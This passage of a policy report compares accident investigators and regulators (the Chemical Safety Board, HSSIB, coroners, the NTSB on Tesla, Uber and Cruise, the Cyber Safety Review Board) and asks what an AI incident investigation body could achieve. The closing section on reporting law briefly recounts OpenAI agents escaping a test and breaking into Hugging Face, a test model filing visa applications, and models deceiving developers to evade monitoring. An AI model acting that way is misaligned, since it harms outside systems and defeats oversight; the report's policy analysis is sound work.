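On February 7, 2008, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, killing 14 people. OSHA stepped up inspections of dusty workplaces. In April the House passed a bill that would have required the agency to issue an interim standard within 90 days, but the Senate never passed it. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009. Metal dust accidents killed three workers at a West Virginia plant in December 2010 and five at a Tennessee plant in 2011. In 2013 the Board voted to classify OSHA's response as unacceptable. OSHA dropped the rule from its agenda in 2017, citing limited resources and other priorities, and has not issued it since.

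The dates do not support blaming all these deaths on OSHA's failure to act on the Board's request. Congress's audit agency found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years, on average, to write a standard. At that pace, a rule requested in November 2006 would have arrived around 2014, after the explosions in Georgia, West Virginia and Tennessee. Only an emergency measure like the one in the House bill could have come sooner. The stronger criticism of OSHA is that it gave up on the rule after eight years of work and more deaths.

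A binding rule might not have been enough either. On May 31, 2017, corn dust exploded at Didion Milling's plant in Cambria, Wisconsin, killing five workers. OSHA's grain standard already applied to dry corn mills like this one, but the company later pleaded guilty to falsifying its cleaning records.

### What companies do with the Board's letters

The Board sent Didion nine recommendations in December 2023, but the company was unresponsive at first. It began to cooperate in August 2025, after the Board took what it describes only as "certain actions" (Chemical Safety Board, 2026), and a year later it had carried out all nine. The company installed engineered safeguards and had outside experts help analyse the dust hazards of its equipment and building. Didion had pleaded guilty almost two years before it began cooperating, so the criminal case alone does not explain the change. This is one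 of the better examples of a company making substantial changes at the request of a body that could not fine it, though OSHA's grain standard probably already required some of the work.

Yenkin-Majestic, a paint and resin company, has behaved very differently. In April 2021, an explosion at its plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed one employee and sent eight others to hospital. The Board found that flammable vapour had escaped through a badly designed and untested cover on a reactor vessel. It made five recommendations in November 2023 and has written to the company three times. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reports that the company had answered none of the letters by October 19, 2026, even though it had pleaded guilty seven weeks earlier to a federal criminal charge over the explosion. The Board used its only remaining sanction, which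 was to tell the public.

TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, writes that companies tend to adopt the Board's guidance anyway. That may be right on average, but it is little help if the companies that ignore the guidance are the most careless ones.

In other cases the operator already knows what investigators would tell it. In May 2026 a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people (Scripps News, *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure*, 2026). The Board used its access to obtain the mill's inspection records. Ten months before the failure, an inspection contractor had found part of the tank's shell thinner than the safe minimum and called the tank "not fit for continued service" without repairs. The tank stayed in use through two more inspections, in October and February, according to Packaging Dive (2026). The Board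 expects to publish its final report in spring 2027.

The agencies that must answer the Board can also be slow. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reports that recommendations to EPA and OSHA on remote isolation, which lets workers shut off a leak from a safe distance, were still open after more than two years. The Board had linked the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019.

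### An agency under threat

The Board has also been fighting for its budget. President Trump's proposal to end its funding from October 2026 was his sixth attempt since 2017, according to OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster. The Clean Air Act establishes the Board, so he cannot abolish it without a change in the law (Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025)). He has instead asked Congress to stop funding it, and Congress has repeatedly declined. In January 2026, Congress approved $14 million for the Board through September 30, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate (Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026)).

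The Board kept working after that date, publicly criticising Yenkin-Majestic in October and releasing a safety video on remote isolation on November 12. But it has just over 40 employees, and AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026) notes that only two of its five seats had been filled since July 2025. An investigation body that makes enemies and has no regulatory role is cheap to run and easy to propose cutting. The CSB has survived largely because its existence does not depend on the White House alone.

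### England's health investigator

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in both National Health Service (NHS) and private care in England. It began in 2017 as a branch of the NHS, modelled on accident investigators in other industries, and became a separate legal body in 2023. It chooses its own cases, though the health secretary can direct it to take one. Its staff can enter premises and demand documents.

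The law creates a "safe space" by barring HSSIB from disclosing what witnesses tell it, or other protected material, except in limited circumstances. The bill that established HSSIB originally let coroners demand this material. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath moved an amendment in the House of Lords to remove that power, according to Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill* (2022), and the government gave way. Whitford (2022), in *Health and Care Bill, Lords Amendments, 30th March 2022*, thanked ministers for accepting the change and argued that investigators need people to be candid.

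HSSIB has a broader power to compel replies than either the NTSB or the CSB. Anyone who receives an HSSIB recommendation must reply in writing by a deadline set in the report, stating what they propose to do, and HSSIB can publish the reply. The duty covers companies as well as public bodies, which could soon matter for AI. Taylor (2026), in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations*, reports that HSSIB has opened an investigation into hospitals' use of ambient voice technology, software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. A supplier of this software would have to reply if HSSIB addressed a recommendation to it.

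In its latest reporting year HSSIB published 16 investigation reports containing 20 recommendations to national bodies. There seems to be no published figure for how many of its recommendations have been carried out, and recipients' replies can be hard to interpret. After an investigation into delays in moving patients to the right place of care, one recipient replied that it planned to create regional health partnerships, which Parliament had already legislated for and which were already being set up. HSSIB's *Harm caused by delays in transferring patients* shows that an update two years later referred to a wide-ranging investigation of the health service that was still to come. Both times, the recipient met its legal duty without committing itself to anything new.

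In 2024 a group led by HSSIB's chief executive examined why health care recommendations so often lead to no change. HSSIB found that organisations struggle to prioritise and pay for them. According to Patient Safety Learning's *HSSIB Report* (2024), the group wanted a shared register of recommendations, a board to monitor them, and a way to refer neglected ones to the health department. Hospitals receive recommendations from many bodies at once, so those from different investigators may compete for the same money and staff.

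### The merger that ministers abandoned

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and regulates hospitals and other care providers. The government included the merger in its Health Bill in May 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) argued that investigations were producing many recommendations without tangible improvements. It said that providers would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator and that the two organisations could learn from each other. The investigators would form a distinct unit, the CQC's other staff would not have access to their protected evidence, and the merger would wait until the CQC had recovered from its own poor performance.

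Opponents feared that staff would be less candid with investigators employed by the body that could prosecute their hospital. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that patient safety managers raised this objection and doubted that the legal protections would last. The CQC itself warned of a conflict of interest. HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court* reported that the regulator was concerned it might end up arguing against itself in the High Court, presumably because one arm could have sought evidence that the other had a duty to protect. The railways keep investigator, regulator and industry apart, and RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists "a little bit of inbuilt conflict" among the merits of that arrangement.

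The government's argument also had a practical weakness, because the merger would have given investigators more influence with hospitals but no more authority over most of the organisations that receive their recommendations. The CQC regulates care providers, whereas HSSIB addressed its 20 latest recommendations to national bodies, such as those that set policy and budgets. In October 2026 ministers dropped the plan, and the Department of Health and Social Care now says the bill will preserve HSSIB's current legal status.

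### Coroners and the duty to reply

The coroner system in England and Wales is a larger test of whether a duty to reply works without a penalty. A coroner who investigates a death and sees a risk of further deaths must send a report to whoever could reduce that risk. The recipient has 56 days to say what it has done or will do, or to explain why it will do nothing.

| Investigator | Who must reply | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
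|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | None |
| CSB | EPA and OSHA | 180 days | None |
| HSSIB | Anyone it addresses | Set in each report | None |
| Coroner | Anyone the report is sent to | 56 days | None |

France and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, read 3,897 of these reports, dating from July 2013 to February 2022, and found 704 in which medicines had played a part. Recipients were legally required to send coroners 1,245 replies to those 704 reports, but the public could see only 615 (49%) on the official website. Some replies may have been sent but not published, so the true response rate is probably higher. The count does not measure whether the replies led to safer prescribing.

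In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing a list of organisations that had not replied. This costs almost nothing, and an AI investigation body could do it from its first day. Comparing the response rates before and after the list appeared would be a good way to measure how much embarrassment alone can achieve.

### When hospitals investigate themselves

Hospitals investigate most of their own accidents, often through root cause analysis, which traces an event back to the conditions that made it possible. Hospital managers can order staff to carry out the recommendations. If investigations failed only because no one could enforce their recommendations, they should work well in hospitals.

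There is little evidence that root cause analysis makes patients safer. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado et al., 2020) reviewed 21 studies and found only two that could link the method, even to some extent, to safer care. Ten of the 21 identified the recommendations as the method's main weakness. Few researchers have measured harm before and after its use, so it may do more good than these studies could detect.

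Researchers often grade recommendations as strong, medium or weak, as Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) did for public hospitals in Hong Kong in *Our first review*. A strong recommendation changes the equipment or the building to make the mistake difficult or impossible, such as by fitting connectors that cannot join the wrong tubes. Weak ones ask people to be more careful, through retraining, a new policy or a reminder. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on local hospital investigations, found that most recommendations were weak and aimed at individuals' knowledge and behaviour. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 analyses from one American institution over eight years. Training was the most common type of solution, making up 20% of the 731 proposed, and the same kinds of event kept happening after repeated analyses.

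The grades rest mostly on engineering judgment rather than measured results, and retraining is sometimes the right answer. But it is probably popular largely because it is quick and cheap and needs no approval from outside the department. Even if a regulator checked that every nurse had attended the course, that would not make the course prevent the next error.

Hospital reviews can also recommend systemic changes without providing for follow-up. *Systematic exploration of local reviews of the care of maternal deaths* examined 140 hospital reviews of women's deaths in the UK and Ireland between 2012 and 2014. Most proposed systemic changes, but 50 showed no sign that anyone had examined the factors contributing to the death. Only 77 gave a timetable and a responsible person, and 19 included an audit.

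When a nurse confuses two similar ampoules, the hospital cannot redesign the manufacturer's packaging, although a regulator could help with that. A developer that investigates its own AI agent can change the model, its permissions and the monitoring around it, so it has less excuse than a hospital for just telling its staff to take more care.

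## Automated cars, private spaceflight and cyberattacks

Chemical plants and hospitals have detailed safety rules, even if regulators have left out some dangers. When investigators first examined driver-assistance systems, private spacecraft and cloud email, few binding rules covered the failures they found. These cases are therefore the closest matches to AI. They show whether companies make expensive changes voluntarily, and what happens when they don't.

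### Autopilot and the six carmakers

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Engineers call this partial automation. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path. The car was travelling at 74 mph just before it hit. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip but detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

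The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, and added that Autopilot's design had let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods. The Board recommended that BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo, which all sold partial automation, restrict the systems to the conditions they were designed for and find a better way to check that drivers were paying attention. Autopilot checked for force on the steering wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

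Investigators also depended on Tesla for evidence, because nobody else had a tool that could read the car's data. An AI investigation body could face the same problem, since a legal right to a developer's logs is much less useful if only the developer can interpret them.

No federal rule required either change. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car regulator, sets safety standards, and carmakers certify that their own cars meet them. The agency can also order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even in a car that meets every standard. But it had closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

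By the time the NTSB finished its report, Tesla had shortened how long drivers could take their hands off the wheel before Autopilot warned them (ETSC, *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*). But it did not answer the recommendations. The other five carmakers had replied by February 2020 (KQED, *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash was playing smartphone game, NTSB says*). In October 2021 Homendy wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to complain that four years had passed without a response (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

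Meanwhile, similar crashes continued. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing an Apple engineer who had been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation for releasing information about the crash (Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB*). A year later, another driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, in a crash much like the one at Williston.

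In March 2026 the NTSB still rated five of the six carmakers' responses on driver attention acceptable and one unacceptable. All six ratings were still open, so an acceptable rating did not mean that the Board had confirmed a finished change. Five companies still cooperated with a body that could not give them orders, which counts against a strong version of the second premise, that operators refuse changes that cost them more than they save. But the changes may have cost those five relatively little, or the companies may have already planned them.

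Tesla probably had more to lose. NHTSA later found that Autopilot's ease of use and the amount of control it took gave drivers more confidence than rival systems did. Tighter limits would have made the product less convenient. Tesla maintained that drivers were responsible for paying attention, and if courts accepted that, the company would pay for only a small share of the harm.

### A recall instead of a rule

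The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that carmakers limited these systems to suitable conditions. In its reply, NHTSA (2020) called the idea "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". It argued that the systems differed too much for a single test and that carmakers could change them after sale with software updates. It also saw no need for a new defect investigation of Autopilot but kept the option open.

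NHTSA changed its mind within about a year. In June 2021 it ordered carmakers to report crashes involving partial automation, and in August it opened an investigation after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes, of which 467 were relevant. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

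NHTSA discussed these findings with Tesla in late 2023. On December 12 the company recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla with Autopilot, to strengthen the system's controls and warnings. The recall came more than six years after the NTSB's recommendations, but only 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation. Tesla could make the change through software, and by January 2025 it had updated 98% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

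The NTSB's contribution to the recall is uncertain. Its 2017 report had already identified the weakness that NHTSA confirmed, but NHTSA opened its investigation because of new crashes. The recall partly contradicts the third premise, that only enforceable rules can bring about such changes. NHTSA had no operational rule about how a car should monitor its driver. It used a general power over dangerous defects, which a regulator can apply to a new technology before it knows enough to write detailed standards.

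A recall may not remove the danger. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether Tesla's changes were adequate, after 20 more crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In November 2026 the agency opened a similar query about the driverless taxi company Waymo. Waymo had updated its software to prevent violations around school buses, but most of the incidents happened after the update (CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*).

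### Ford repeats the problem

Ford did not sell partial automation in 2017, so it was not among the companies that received the NTSB's recommendations. In early 2024 two Mustang Mach-Es using Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people.

Ford had already adopted much of what the NTSB had asked of its competitors. Its hands-free system, BlueCruise, worked only on approved highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. But in the five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), each glance was long enough to reset the timer that would have triggered a warning. The Philadelphia driver was probably using a phone. When investigators had someone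 hold a phone near the top of the steering wheel, the camera system recorded the person as looking at the road.

The crashes also showed how little the regulator knew. Ford learned of the first crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the second from the NTSB about a month after it happened. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed about 85% of the partial-automation crash reports NHTSA received from carmakers. Tesla's cars did not necessarily cause 85% of the crashes, because most of the company's reports came from data its cars transmitted automatically, whereas Ford had not designed its data collection to detect crashes it had to report.

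In 2017 the NTSB asked for federal rules requiring vehicles to record what these systems were doing before a crash. NHTSA planned to consider such a rule but dropped the plan in 2025, and in 2026 the NTSB closed its three recommendations on crash data, classifying the response to them as unacceptable. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash. The European Union has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems since July 2022.

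The NTSB asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring and to stop drivers from turning off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Ford promised the recommendations "serious consideration", according to KVIA, a Texas television station. Ford also pointed out that the investigation had found no equipment failures.

### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in, and relied on a human operator to intervene, but the operator had been watching a video on her phone.

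Uber stopped its road tests immediately, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two operators in each car, monitored them more closely and left Volvo's emergency braking on. No federal rule required these precautions, and the NTSB did not finish its investigation until November 2019. The Board then asked Uber to complete a safety management system. It also asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, but submission remained voluntary.

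The Uber case is good evidence that a company can make substantial changes before a rule requires them. But the extra operators were a small expense compared with losing the whole programme, which Uber could not run without public roads. The second premise therefore does not predict that Uber would refuse. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020, so there is little evidence about whether the changes would have lasted.

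The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, depended much more on a regulator. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it video of the first impact but had not disclosed the dragging, which the department learned about from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had failed to point out what it showed. Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950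 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

The department could suspend Cruise's permit, including for withholding information, so it did not need a detailed rule about how a driverless car should pull over. Cruise later faced other penalties, including a $1.5 million fine from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. An investigation body without a regulator could publish its suspicion that a company had hidden evidence, but could not take the cars off the road.

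After the accident, Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company cut about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Other developers could conclude that it is better to be candid, but they could also conclude that a single accident can destroy a company and that they should tell investigators as little as possible. A safe harbour would have to protect honest reporting without protecting companies that conceal what happened.

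### Spaceflight without passenger-safety rules

In 2004 Congress barred the FAA for eight years from making most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft, to let the industry develop with less regulation. Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently until January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. In the meantime, companies must warn customers about the risks and tell them that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) calls this an "informed consent regime".

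The FAA still licenses launches to protect the public. Some of its requirements for crewed flights, such as crew training and the ability to put out a cabin fire, can also protect those on board, although GAO explains that the FAA justifies them as protection for people on the ground. The law also lets the FAA restrict a design feature or practice that has already caused a serious injury or death, or come close to doing so. The FAA therefore has some power to act on an investigation, but it generally has to wait for something to go wrong.

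On October 31, 2014, SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight over California. Scaled Composites had built the craft for Virgin Galactic, which planned to sell rides to tourists. The craft's tail could rotate upwards to slow its return from space. The co-pilot unlocked this mechanism too early, while the craft was still accelerating, and aerodynamic forces moved the tail. The co-pilot died, and the pilot parachuted to the ground with serious injuries.

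The NTSB found that Scaled Composites had not protected the craft against a single human error. Its designers had assumed that trained test pilots would not make such a mistake. Investigators also criticised the FAA's oversight. Scientific American reported that FAA managers had kept some of their staff's questions from reaching the company, and that the agency had excused the company from certain requirements on human and software errors without being asked.

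Before the NTSB published its findings in July 2015, Virgin Galactic had added a device to stop pilots from unlocking the tail too early. It had a strong commercial reason to do so, because the accident had destroyed its only finished SpaceShipTwo and it could hardly sell tickets for a craft that one mistaken movement could break apart. Like earlier rocket failures, this accident provides little evidence of whether companies would make changes that mainly protect other people.

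The NTSB made ten recommendations, eight to the FAA and two to the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, an industry group. They covered topics such as guidance on human error, better contact between inspectors and companies, and a database of lessons from accidents. The FAA could do all of this without a new rule on passenger safety. The NTSB appears to have asked only for what the law allowed, so even full acceptance would not show that the ban on such rules was harmless.

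The federation promised to carry out the two recommendations it received promptly, and the FAA promised to respond within 90 days (*FAA Will Respond to NTSB's SpaceShipTwo Report Within 90 Days*). The FAA has since expanded its advice on protecting people aboard, including with a new edition in 2023. But companies do not have to follow this advice, and its publication does not show that they changed their designs.

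As of May 2025, no passenger had died on a commercial human spaceflight. This record is encouraging, but there have been far too few flights to show that voluntary safety measures are enough.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board was close to an AI investigation body without a regulator. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after 30 years of calls for a cybersecurity version of the NTSB, and it started work in February 2022. Its members were government officials and private-company experts who served part-time. It could make recommendations but could not subpoena evidence, require a reply or order a change. OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?* presented it as a model for AI because the government had set it up quickly.

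The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known review concerned an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital proof that a user had logged in. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

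Microsoft cooperated with the review, which took about seven months. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the Board as calling the intrusion "preventable" and saying that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. This criticism was unusually blunt for a body that relied on voluntary evidence.

The Board's questions also led Microsoft to correct a public statement during the review. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a theory about how the hackers got the key. It later realised it had no evidence for an important part of this theory, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Neither Microsoft nor the Board established how the key was stolen. A subpoena might not have helped if the relevant logs no longer existed, but the Board had no independent way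 to find out whether Microsoft had missed something.

Microsoft had already started a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024, about a month after the Board's report, it expanded the programme and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. He said 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and it was acting on all 16. Joyce (2024) wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its security, but he was a member of the Board and so not a neutral judge of the Board's influence.

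This is the strongest evidence in these cases that public findings can get a powerful company to change its behaviour without a binding rule. But the US government was both a victim of the intrusion and one of Microsoft's biggest customers, and it could take its business elsewhere, even if switching would have been difficult. An AI developer whose product harmed people who were not its customers would face less pressure. Microsoft's programme also began before the report, and much of the evidence about its progress comes from the company itself.

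### Conflicts of interest and dismissal

Critics of the Cyber Safety Review Board objected that its private-sector members worked for companies that might compete with, sell to or depend on the company under review. Google's Heather Adkins, the Board's deputy chair, did not take part in the Microsoft review. Recusal deals with an obvious conflict but removes expertise, because the few people who understand a specialised industry often work in it. The NTSB also uses company experts, but it writes its own conclusions.

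Government members also had conflicts, since a review could embarrass their own agencies. Biden's order had directed the Board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies' networks through widely used software. The Board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, another widely used software product, and never carried out a full SolarWinds review. Officials said others had already studied the attack closely. Even if that was a good reason, a board that answers to the government cannot easily prove that it chose its cases independently.

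In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The department said it wanted to end the misuse of resources. The administration didn't need a vote in Congress because the Board, unlike the Chemical Safety Board, existed only by executive order. In November 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed a new review board for cyberattacks and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

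### How quickly the companies changed

| Case | Evidence powers | Who could compel change | What changed | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | NTSB had subpoena power but needed Tesla to read the data | NHTSA, through a recall | Stronger controls and warnings | Over 6 years after the NTSB's recommendations |
| Uber | NTSB had subpoena power | Arizona could stop tests there | Two operators per car, emergency braking left on | 9 months after the crash |
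| Cruise | California could demand information from permit holders | California, by suspending permits; NHTSA, through a recall | Driverless service stopped, then software recalled | About 3 weeks, then about 5 weeks, after the crash |
| SpaceShipTwo | NTSB had subpoena power | FAA, within narrow limits | Device to prevent early unlocking | Within 9 months of the accident |
| Microsoft email | None; the company cooperated | No regulator with specific authority over cloud security | Security programme, then executive pay tied to security | Programme began 5 months after the intrusion |

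The speeds are not directly comparable, because stopping a taxi service takes less work than redesigning a spacecraft. But the table suggests that a company can act quickly without an order if the accident threatens its business. Tesla could keep selling cars while it ignored the NTSB, and it made the wider change only after NHTSA became involved.

Most of these changes also applied only to the company that had the accident, so Cruise did not have to adopt Uber's precautions, nor Ford the changes in Tesla's recall. This supports the third premise more than the individual cases do, because it concerns changes across an industry. By contrast, the European Union has since July 2026 required every new car to have a system that warns a distracted driver, even if the carmaker has never had a fatal crash with partial automation.

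## What the law requires after an AI incident

Agencies with legal power over Tesla and Cruise eventually got both companies to change their cars. The fourth premise of the argument for a regulator is that no authority has such power over AI developers. As of December 2026, this is mostly true in the United States, where three states have passed incident reporting laws and the federal government relies on requests and warnings. The European Commission does have such power, although it does not appear to have ordered any changes after an incident.

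### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to alert the authorities. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in "death or bodily injury".
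- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing "death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

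A difficult case for the law arose in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

The first three categories clearly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is harder to rule out. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the law also requires that they deceived the developer and that there is evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute both. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report.

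The developer makes this judgment first, and officials may never hear of an incident it decides not to report. Officials heard of this one because OpenAI published it. Aviation sets a much lower threshold, since aircraft operators must report some near misses in which nobody was hurt.

Even when an incident must be reported, the report may give an investigator little to use. Under the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it need not give the cause. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explained, and companies can have trade secrets removed before legislators see the reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found it unclear what would happen after the state received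 a report. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on incidents by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

SB 53 does contain one kind of operational rule. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. An investigation that showed a developer had broken its own framework could lead to a penalty. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The penalty is also small. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it. In the earlier example, the expected penalty had to exceed $14 million a year before the operator would make the change.

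New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. They define a critical safety incident as California does, so developers will report the same rare events sooner. Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met the definition. OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

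### Requests from Washington

Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken into someone else's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would also be hard to apply to such a break-in, because it requires proof that the attacker meant to access a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors would struggle to show that any person intended what an agent did on its own.

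In late September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The companies committed to several layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it creates no legal duty.

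The administration also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. A day later, Axios reported the task force's position that companies had a national security obligation to disclose and remedy such incidents. Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement.

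*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on October 15. A company that ignored the warning would displease the White House but would not break any law. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is designing a system for developers to report incidents.

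*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force might also let the industry set up its own safety standards body. The nuclear industry's INPO shows that such a body can work, but it had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down.

By November the task force was discussing how to encourage reporting, although accounts differ on whose reports it wanted. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, described ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, reported that officials had advised federal agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months if they reported incidents. If the second account is right, the safe harbour would be weak, because advice to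 federal agencies does not stop victims or states from suing.

Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the rule needed to put it into effect was still awaiting White House review on November 10, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The law puts the duty to report on the organisation attacked, so if an AI agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report it, but the agent's developer would not.

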